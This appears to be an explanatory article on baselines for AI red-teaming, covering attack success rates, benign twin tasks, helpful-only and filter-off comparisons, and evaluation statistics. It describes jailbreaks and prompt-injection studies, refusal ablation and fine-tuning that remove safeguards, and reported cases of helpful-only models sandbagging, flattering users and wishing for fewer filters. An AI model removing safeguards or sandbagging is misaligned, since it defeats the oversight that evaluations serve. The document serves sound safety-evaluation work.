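# Baseline capability checks in AI red-teaming: using a fixed reference suite to interpret results

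## What a red-team result leaves open, and what a baseline adds

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. A tester might ask a chatbot for instructions that its developer trained it to withhold, or plant a malicious instruction in a forum post and watch whether an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) carries it out. Some testers write jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse. Traditionally, red-teaming produces a collection of failures for the developer to fix. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that testers increasingly also use it to produce numbers and rank systems or safeguards by them.

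Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another model. The rate counts goals rather than attempts because testers often try the same goal several times. If a tester phrases a request for a phishing page in twenty ways and one of them works, that usually counts as one goal achieved out of one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a rate of this kind, the proportion of passes and failures, as their main or only measure.

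If a report gives a model an ASR of 10%, the model may have resisted the other 90% of the attacks, or it may have attempted the harmful task and failed. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Harness Matters* that a failed attack on a web agent "has an ambiguous meaning": the agent may not have understood the task, may not have managed to operate the page, or may never have reached the state in which the attack could work. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on applications built around agents, separates unsuccessful attacks from runs with insufficient evidence, because a timeout or an attack that never arrived does not show resistance.

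### Capability, willingness and the baseline

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and has good prompts and equipment. Willingness is how often it attempts a request instead of refusing or ignoring it. A model can look safe just because it lacks capability. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that ranks as less harmful than GPT-5 in one respect because it cannot produce a weapon design.

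Capability is visible only under favourable conditions, and elicitation means creating those conditions through prompting, tools, computing budget or additional training. It takes more effort than one might expect. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried ten prompting strategies with each jailbreak and kept the best score, because no strategy was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored well below its published results in their standard set-up, even with no attack, so they retested it at maximum reasoning effort.

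A baseline is the score that a tester compares with the model's score under attack. The tester measures it in a reference condition, a stated version of the model and situation, normally without the attack. The tasks form a reference suite, a fixed set with fixed settings and scoring that testers reuse so that results stay comparable. In one common design, each harmful task has a benign twin, a harmless task that needs the same steps. If the harmful task is to send a user's private file to a stranger, the twin might be to send a public file to a colleague. If the model can't do the twin task, its failure on the harmful task is not evidence of restraint.

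### Attempt and success

The relation between willingness, capability and harm fits in one line:

P(harmful success) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

The ASR estimates the left-hand side. The first factor on the right is willingness under attack, and the second is capability under attack. Earlier work on chatbots used much the same split. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, score a refusal as zero and any other answer by how specific and convincing it is, so a high score requires both willingness and capability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define one rate for how often a jailbreak gets an answer other than a refusal and another for how often such an answer is correct.

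The equation holds by definition as long as every harmful success counts as an attempt. That condition needs care with agents, because Wu and colleagues observed unsafe actions even in tests with no injected instruction or deceptive content. A tester who counts only cases of stated harmful intent as attempts would miss these actions, so it is safer to count an attempt whenever the agent starts on the harmful steps.

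An ASR alone cannot determine two unknown factors. A tester can read the transcripts and count attempts directly, or can use a baseline to estimate the second factor. In the latter case the completion rate on the benign twins stands in for the chance of success given an attempt:

P(attempt) ≈ ASR ÷ benign completion rate

This step needs assumptions that the first equation did not:

- The twins are as hard as the harmful tasks.
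- The attack leaves the model's ability intact. Often it does not: Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks cost the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, against 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.
- The model's attempts do not cluster on the tasks that it finds easy, or on those that it finds hard.
- The tester has brought out the model's full ability on the twins. A baseline that is too low makes the estimated attempt rate too high.

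If the quotient is well above 100%, at least one of these has failed, or the judge has counted successes that did not happen.

### Two models with the same score

In a hypothetical example, a tester gives models A and B the same 100 harmful tasks, and each model completes ten, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%. The tester then gives both models a benign version of each task. Model A completes 95 of these and model B completes 12.

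| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 10% | 10% |
| Benign twins completed | 95% | 12% |
| Estimated attempt rate | 0.10 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 11% | 0.10 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 83% |
| ASR if completion were 95% and attempts stayed the same | 10% | 79% |

Suppose A and B complete the harmful tasks they attempt at the same rate as they complete benign tasks. Then A attempted about 11 of the harmful tasks, while B attempted about 83 and failed at 73 of them. A's low score would then come mostly from refusing or ignoring the attacks, and B's mostly from lack of capability.

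B's lack of ability is not a reliable safeguard, because developers spend most of their effort making models more capable. A new model version, better tools or a larger computing budget could each raise B's completion rate without making it any less willing. With A's ability and its own present willingness, B would complete about 79 of the 100 harmful tasks. A, at its present willingness, would complete only about 11% even with perfect ability. The two developers therefore have different work to do, although their red-team reports give the same headline figure.

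The weak point of the 83% estimate is its assumption about clustering. Suppose B can do exactly twelve of the tasks. It might have attempted only the ten at which it succeeded, or those ten and all 88 that were beyond it, so its true attempt rate could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. Matching each task with its twin gives a firmer result. If all ten successes are among the twelve tasks whose twins B completed, then B did harm on ten of the twelve tasks where it was able to. This is again 83%, but it requires no assumption about the other 88 tasks. The same count for A is ten out of 95. With only twelve tasks, the 95% confidence interval for B's rate (by Wilson's method) is wide, from about 55% to 95%, but it does not overlap A's, which runs from about 6% to 18%. Some benchmarks build this restriction into the metric. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, excludes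 from its ASR the cases in which the agent was not capable enough to reach the planted instruction.

Real agents show the same pattern, in a milder form. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, planted malicious instructions in forum posts, chat messages and shared files that agents encountered while controlling a desktop computer. A script checked whether the harm had occurred, and a language model read each transcript to decide whether the agent had tried. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ASR of 31%, as did OpenAI's Operator when a simulated user approved every confirmation request. But Claude attempted 74% of the attacks and Operator 48%, so Claude succeeded in about 42% of the cases it attempted and Operator in about 65%. These ratios are approximate because an attack counted if it worked in any of three runs, and because different judges scored attempts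 and successes.

In a smaller test, Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often and read every transcript by hand. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the later Opus 4.6 both had an ASR of 50%. Of the 25 attacks that failed against Sonnet, 15 failed because the agent never reached the planted instruction and seven because it tried to follow the instruction but could not finish. It ignored the instruction in the other three. Opus 4.6 recognised all 25 of the attacks that failed against it. Opus 4.5, which came between these two models, had an ASR of 83%. It had few of Sonnet's difficulties and detected the attack in only three cases.

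That is close to what one would fear from model B, and Liao and colleagues also conclude that better capability without better defences raises the risk. But Opus 4.6 is a reason not to treat the 79% in the table as a forecast. It was the most capable agent in the test, yet it had a much lower ASR than its predecessor because it detected far more of the attacks. The projection for B assumes that its developer makes the model more capable without addressing its willingness.

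### High rates built on useless answers

A high ASR can mislead in the opposite direction when the judge counts any compliant answer as a success, even a worthless one. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published claim of 43% ASR against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also compared automated judges with human raters on a scale from 0 to 1, and a judge that searched only for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average. In terms of the equation, such a judge reports the attempt rate as the rate of harmful success.

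A stricter judge removes much of the error, but explaining a poor answer still requires a baseline. The model may have lacked the knowledge to answer, or the jailbreak may have garbled a request that the model would otherwise have answered well. Nikolić and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much a jailbreak has reduced a model's ability without knowing how well the model performs when nothing triggers a refusal.

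### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Much red-teaming needs no baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to find examples of bad behaviour, including unforeseen kinds, without trying to measure how common they are. If a bank wants to know whether an outsider can get its support agent to reveal another customer's balance, one confirmed case is enough. That case shows that the agent both can and will do this, so the agent's score on harmless lookups would add nothing.

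Evidence of a leak has to show that private data reached someone with no right to it. As *GreyZone* notes, an agent's own statement that it has disclosed the data is not proof.

However, if the bank's testers find nothing and want to offer that as reassurance, they need a baseline to rule out the possibility that the attacks failed because the agent was unable to carry them out. They also need one if they report an ASR as a measure of resistance or claim that one model resists attacks better than another. A new safeguard that halves the ASR, for example, may have made the agent more careful or just worse at everything.

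### The order of work

A baseline check has six steps, and the order matters because each step limits what the later ones can show.

1. Choose the comparison. The reference condition might be the same model on benign twins, or a helpful-only model, meaning a version that its developer trained to comply with all requests. This choice determines what a difference between the two scores means.
2. Choose the tasks, and settle them before anyone has seen the attack results. A tester who picks the twins afterwards can, without intending it, pick ones that make the model look resistant or helpless.
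3. Elicit the model's full ability on those tasks.
4. Run the attacked condition with the same tools, time limits and scoring. If the attacked agent has ten steps and the unattacked one has fifty, the gap between their scores reflects the step limit as well as the attack.
5. Compare the two scores, task by task where the tasks come in pairs. Set aside the runs in which the attack never reached the model, and report how many there were.
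6. Keep the reference fixed. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and date of access, the random seeds, the system prompts, the version of any model that acts as judge and the scoring rubric, since even a small change of prompt may alter a safety judgement substantially. The same care applies to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and action loop. A baseline from March is of little use for an attack in September if the judge or the harness has changed in between.

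## Choosing what to compare the attacked model with

Suppose a jailbroken chatbot produces working attack code on 12 of 100 tasks. A tester could compare that 12% with the chatbot's score without the jailbreak, its score on harmless programming tasks, or the score of a version without safeguards, last year's model, or a programmer with a search engine. Each comparison gives a different gap, with different possible causes. Testers should choose the comparison that fits their question, but often they have to choose based on what they can access. A developer can switch off its own filters, while an outsider usually has to work with the product as sold.

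### The same model without the attack

The easiest reference condition to run is the same model on the same tasks and in the same set-up, without the attack. It requires no more access than the attack did, and comparing the two sets of results shows how much the attack changed them.

On harmful tasks this baseline mostly measures willingness, because a safety-trained model refuses most of them. The score is seldom exactly zero, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results for harmful requests sent in seven languages without a jailbreak. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation), the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time. The grading was deliberately strict, and roughly 5% of the answers counted as harmful without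 any attack. If a jailbreak then reached 8% on the same requests, it would have added only about three percentage points.

On the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, the harmless rate was 99.53%. The attacked model and the baseline therefore have to share a system prompt. If a tester attacked the website version but took the baseline from the API, a jailbreak could raise the harmful rate from 0.5% to 5% and appear to have had no effect.

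On harmless tasks, the same condition measures capability. The tester applies the jailbreak to questions that the model would answer anyway and checks whether the answers get worse. Some researchers first train the model to refuse a harmless topic, so that the jailbreak has a refusal to overcome. With agents, testers usually use the user's own task without the planted instruction, which shows whether the agent can operate its tools at all. But an agent that can complete the user's task, such as ordering a book, may still be unable to complete the attacker's, such as exporting an address book.

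### The same model on benign twins

A benign twin is a harmless version of the attack task, such as exporting a harmless list, and it directly tests the ability that the original task requires. Using twins requires only ordinary access to the model, but writing them takes a good deal of work. The obvious confound is that a twin may be easier or harder than the original.

Safeguards can also confound the comparison, because filters can react to a request's topic as well as its intent. Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 with a wide margin and accepts that they block some harmless work. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who writes harmless security exercises to compare with the harmful tasks may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1 without knowing it. Logging which model answered each request would reveal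 the problem. Moving the harmless exercises further from security would avoid it, but would also make them less similar to the harmful tasks.

### The same weights with the filters off

Developers protect a model in layers. Refusal training changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, while the system prompt and filters are separate from them. If a tester switches off only the filters, the weights stay the same, and any change in the score comes from the filters.

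Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a very close comparison because they have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. In cybersecurity, a probe reads Fable's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything it flags to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange.

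With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a test that starts from known crashes in Firefox 147, with some of the browser's defences removed. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities using Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions the testers got one, but only by having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Fable had written its parts in response to requests that looked defensive, educational or otherwise harmless.

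The Mythos result makes it hard to attribute Fable's failures to inability, since the same weights readily produce exploits. But the two tests used different tasks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the filters. Measuring that effect would require running Mythos 5.1 on the tasks that Trajectory Labs used.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 complicates even the comparison between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found that Fable's filters fired consistently across all its tests of cyber capability, so Fable performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. On such tasks, the gap between Fable and Mythos is in effect the gap between an older model and a newer one. A tester who wants to measure the effect of blocking alone should count a flagged request as blocked, regardless of how Opus 4.8 then answers it.

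The other difficulty is getting access to a model without safeguards. Outsiders need a place in a vetting programme or the developer's cooperation, unless the developer publishes scores both with and without safeguards. Even a model without filters can still refuse. Refusals tended to make Anthropic's red-teaming, its trials with human users and its automated tests on known biological weapons understate the model's ability, so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for several of these scores.

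### Helpful-only versions

A helpful-only version is meant to show what the model could do if it never refused. Normally only the developer has one, though some developers give outside evaluators access. Its weights are not identical to the attacked model's, so comparing the two requires assuming that they differ only in refusals.

Developers can build a helpful-only version of a model by keeping refusals out of its later training or by training them out of a finished model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only GPT-4o built the first way. Its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the later training data, then trained the model against a reward model to answer every query. In tests, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. These came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model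 showed no general misalignment.

Training out refusals can change much else. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger examined existing helpful-only models in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), including versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and two altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Several of their findings bear on baselines:

- The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often still refused harmful prompts. Its score on harmful tasks would understate its ability.
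- The helpful-only Opus 4.5 was more prone than the ordinary version to sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. The test was simple arithmetic, with information that a high score would get in the way of a goal in the system prompt. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of accuracy.
- Most of the models went on helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse. They are no use for measuring how well a system prompt protects the released model.
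- Many agreed with users who expressed delusions. A model like that may also let a red-teamer's bad plan pass, which makes it a poorer adviser than the released model would be if it were willing.
- One of the Qwen versions, Jinx, suggested criminal acts to users and wished for world domination. If an agent built on such a model did harm unprompted, the fine-tuning might be the cause.

To find out where these traits come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models showed many of the same faults. When the harmful examples were replaced with the same amount of benign data, the models continued to refuse and showed no flagrant misalignment. This suggests that the compliance examples caused the faults, rather than fine-tuning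 itself. One plausible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of harmful answers learns not to refuse, but may also learn to be an assistant that never objects to anything, or one that dislikes restrictions. Outputs from the helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer safety filters so that it could help users better.

Better training reduces many of these faults. The researchers wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models on questions about it, in some cases adding synthetic documents that described it. These models were less misaligned, seldom disowned their harmful answers and were more willing to refuse when a system prompt asked them to. However, they still flattered users, and the versions trained on synthetic documents sandbagged much more than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Sandbagging is a serious fault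 in a capability baseline, so the helpful-only model that behaves best in other respects may not be the best choice.

A helpful-only version can also react differently to further training, which matters if a tester fine-tunes it to bring out a skill. When OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3-mini with rewards for wrong answers, the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports no meaningful difference between GPT-4o models with and without earlier safety training after supervised training on wrong answers.

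Anthropic encountered two of these problems with Mythos 5.1. Its helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also gave expert testers over-optimistic plans and guessed quantities. The released model has the same faults, but they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, which was also a snapshot from earlier in training. Anthropic judged that the refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anyone with both versions can make a partial check by running them on harmless tasks that neither refuses. If the scores already differ there, refusals cannot explain the whole difference on harmful tasks.

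### An open-weight model fine-tuned to stop refusing

Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, which outsiders cannot do at will with most commercial models. Comparing the model before and after its safeguards are removed shows what a determined user could get from the published weights. This is the most important question for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot enforce a filter on somebody else's computer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides software for removing the safeguards and making this comparison. Its main case study covers Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. These models are old and have fairly simple safeguards, so their results should not be used as estimates for current models.

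The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is fine-tuning, for instance on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. It takes the difference between the model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts as a "refusal direction", r. It then removes that direction from every weight matrix W whose output could carry it:

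W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

After this the model can no longer write anything along r into its internal state.

A direct test of the result would put realistic dangerous questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they measured two things separately. For compliance in biology they used 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and a judge that recorded whether the model answered. For knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves. The software does not wait for a written answer to these. It takes whichever of the four options the model rates most probable, so even a model that was about to refuse yields an answer. Then:

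effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the increase in the product of compliance and accuracy when the safeguards are removed. This product has the same form as the equation for harmful success, with compliance in place of attempts and accuracy in place of success.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied far more often than the other original models even with its safeguards in place.

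If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the score of a model with 55% accuracy rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and that of a model with 85% accuracy from about 0.04 to 0.81. With the safeguards on, the two models' scores are close. Dombrowski and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, while the modified ones scored higher the larger they were. Someone who tested only the released versions would have missed the growth in risk.

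The absolute values are less reliable. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that knew nothing and never refused would still score about 0.25. The researchers also acknowledge that the product is too high if a model is more accurate on harmless questions than on dangerous ones. Fine-tuning itself causes an error in the other direction. On 100 trivia questions that called for written answers, the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in the larger models. Refusal ablation did little or no damage. The multiple-choice test did not show the loss from fine-tuning, so a tester who relied on it could mistake a damaged model for an intact one.

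The largest model is also not quite comparable with the rest. It was too big to run through the toolkit on the team's hardware, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy by a separate procedure and did not try refusal ablation on it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, adds that the small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do.

Fine-tuning can also serve as a cautious guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues point out that testing with prompts can only set a lower limit on a model's worst behaviour. They tested five prompt-based attacks, and six that alter weights or activations, against techniques meant to remove harmful abilities. The success rates of the altering attacks predicted those of prompt attacks held back from the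 analysis, and tended to overestimate them. Fine-tuning also undid the best "unlearning" methods, which aim to erase dangerous knowledge, within 16 steps, so a low score from prompts alone does not show that the knowledge has gone.

An open-weight model can't serve as a baseline for a closed one. If a tester uses a modified Llama to estimate what an attacked commercial model could do, the comparison reflects every difference between the two models as well as the effect of the attack.

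### An earlier or rival model

A developer deciding whether to release a new model may ask whether it gives attackers anything they cannot already get elsewhere. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 adds nothing on cyber tasks beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered, because flagged cyber requests fall back to Opus 4.8. This kind of comparison measures only relative risk, so a new model can be no worse than an older one and still be dangerous if the older one was.

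Testers need only ordinary access to compare the attacked model with an older one, as long as the older model is still available. But the two models differ in training, refusals, filters and often in how testers ran them, so a difference in their results could come from any of these.

The version of a test can even change which of two models scores higher. Anthropic updated its set-up for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology that include images, so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The differences are small, and Anthropic does not regard them as meaningful. But comparing Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the new version with the old scores would place it above Mythos 5, when on the same version it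 scores just below.

Rerunning the older model whenever the test changes keeps the comparison fair. After Anthropic replaced some of the tasks in an automated attack on its safeguards, along with the model that checks for cheating, it retested three earlier models alongside Fable 5.1. Rivals' models are harder to rerun. Anthropic generally takes their figures from published results or public leaderboards, where another developer chose the prompts, tools and computing budget.

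### People working without the model

The comparisons so far all measure a model's output. To show whether the model changes what a person can do, evaluators have to compare people who use it with people who attempt the same task without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also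 listed irrelevant ones. The product was a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

With so few successes, though, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures tended to favour the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059), and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results,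 the team also devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so a slight harm is possible but a very large benefit is unlikely.

The internet-only group shows how often people succeed without AI, which a model-only baseline can't measure. In cell culture, 68.8% of the participants with AI succeeded, and more than half of the internet-only group managed the same task using videos and web pages. Without that comparison, the 68.8% might look like alarming proof of what AI can teach a novice.

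The trial also measures the person and the model together. Language models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, but a benchmark does not require anyone to notice a wrong answer or keep cells alive. The models gave participants good step-by-step help with cell culture but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

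Asking people what they could have done without the model is a poor substitute for a control group. In a planning exercise for Anthropic, teams of biologists and AI specialists used Mythos 5.1 to design a defence against a crop disease, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. Every team had the model, so nobody tested that belief. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the internet-only group grew more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped, while the group with models grew less convinced.

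A human comparison is expensive. This one required a laboratory, ethical approval and two months of paid participants, and its result applies to the models and users of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more practised users could each increase the benefit of using a model. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. It therefore cannot show that a correct protocol extracted from a current model by a jailbreak would be harmless. Its findings are a reason to report a correct protocol and a completed experiment as separate results.

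### Which condition fits which question

A single report may need two or three of these conditions. For example, if an attack on a commercial agent fails, testers can use benign twins to check whether the agent was able to do the task, and run the same weights without filters to check whether the filters stopped the attack. They should report the two gaps separately because the gaps have different causes.

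| Question | Reference condition | Access needed | What else could explain a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the attack change? | Same model and tasks, no attack | Ordinary | A different system prompt; on harmful tasks, refusals hide capability |
| Could the model have carried out the steps? | Same model on benign twins | Ordinary, plus the work of writing twins | Twins easier or harder than the originals; filters that react to the topic |
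| How much do the filters hold back? | Same weights, filters off | Developer's cooperation or vetted access | A fallback model that answers flagged requests |
| What could the model do if it never refused? | Helpful-only version | Developer's cooperation | Leftover refusals, sandbagging, changes of character, a different snapshot |
| What could a user get from published weights? | Open-weight model fine-tuned to stop refusing | The weights and enough computing power | Damage from fine-tuning; incomplete removal of refusals |
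| Does this model add to what other models already offer? | Earlier or rival model, rerun on the same test | Ordinary, while the model remains available | Any difference in training, safeguards or test set-up |
| Does the model change what people achieve? | People working without the model, assigned at random | Participants, facilities and ethical approval | Users' skill with the model; chance, if few people succeed |

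## Choosing and freezing the reference tasks

Once testers have chosen a reference condition, they need tasks to run in it. They can write these themselves, as with benign twins, or take them from existing benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives official guidance on using benchmarks. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It leaves out red-teaming, but most of the advice applies because a baseline is an ordinary capability test.

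### What makes a task suitable

Reference tasks should have verifiable answers. A script that checks a number or looks for a file scores the same output the same way every time, whereas a judge model may be influenced by the odd style that a jailbreak produces. However, automatic scoring draws testers towards tasks that a machine can mark. Where testers need a judge model, the International Network advises comparing its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so a fall from 80% to 25% is a total loss of the measured capability.

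The reference task should also require the same skills as the harmful task. For example, an agent that forwards a private file has to operate an email program and keep track of several steps, and a chemistry quiz tests neither skill. Testers should record whether a benchmark measures the relevant ability directly, measures a related ability, or only predicts the relevant one.

The tasks should vary enough in difficulty to keep the score well away from 0% and 100%. A model that fails nearly every task has little room to score lower under attack, and one that solves every task easily may lose much of its ability before any answer changes. A pilot run will show whether the range is right. But if testers keep the tasks that the model solved in the pilot and then use the pilot score as the baseline, they will overstate the damage from the attack, because some of those successes were luck and the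 score would drop on a second run even without an attack. They should pilot on other models, or measure the baseline again after selecting the tasks. With results from many models, they can also estimate how hard each question is, as NIST did by fitting a statistical model to the answers of 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

Harmless tasks can trigger refusals. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave a group of models harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them and o3-mini 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%. A baseline made of such prompts would badly understate what Haiku can do. Testers should check the unattacked transcripts for refusals and, when a task causes one, replace it for every model in the comparison.

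Finally, the tasks should not appear in the model's training data. Yu and colleagues warn that models now train on so much of the internet that their training data may include test questions assumed to be new to them. A memorised answer raises the baseline without showing an ability the model could apply to a new harmful task. Memorisation also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since an attack may affect recall and reasoning differently. Tasks written after the model's training cutoff are the safest. For older tasks, testers can change the names and numbers and see whether the score falls.

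### How many tasks

GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error (SE) and 95% interval are:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

95% interval = 80% ± 1.96 × SE ≈ 80% ± 5.6 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool that its makers could have written. The confidence interval is for the model's average score on that pool, so it accounts for the chance that the sampled questions are easier or harder than the rest.

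Testers may have fewer questions to score than the full set, because they must leave out any questions they used to adjust prompts for a model's best performance. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final measurement. For GPQA Diamond, that leaves 40 to 59 questions and gives an interval of ±10 to 12 points.

The formula above fails on small suites and extreme scores. If a model solves none of 50 tasks, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though there were no doubt at all. Wilson's method, which *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses for this reason, gives 0% to about 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals whenever there are fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the simple formula rests.)

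### Using the same questions in both conditions

What matters in a baseline check is usually the difference between two scores, and testers can measure it more precisely by asking the same questions with and without the attack. A hard question tends to be hard both times, so much of the luck in the selection cancels out. Let dᵢ be the attacked score on question i minus the baseline score on that question, and d̄ the average of these differences. Then:

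SE(d̄) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE(d̄). If every answer is either right or wrong, the result depends only on the answers that change. With b answers going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the standard error is approximately:

SE(d̄) ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a model gets 158 of the 198 questions right without a jailbreak and 138 with it, a loss of 10.1 points. If testers treat the two runs as separate samples, the interval for the loss is 1.6 to 18.6 points. If they instead compare the same two runs question by question, and find that 30 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the interval narrows to 4.0 to 16.2 points.

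Testers can use the same quantities to plan the size of the suite. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula comes to:

n ≈ 7.85 × V / δ²

V is the variance of the differences dᵢ. If about 20% of the answers change, detecting a ten-point loss takes roughly 150 questions and a five-point loss roughly 620. A small suite is enough to check whether a jailbreak severely reduces the model's capability, but showing that it causes no loss requires a large one.

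Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces V. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons between models, the first kind was typically the larger. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significant if testers take single answers and ignore the pairing. With pairing the figure is 8 points, and with pairing and averaging together it is 2 to 4. Miller gives an example with 198 questions in which ten answers per question, instead of one, reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (There is a slip in the variance used there. The stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8, which does not alter the lesson.)

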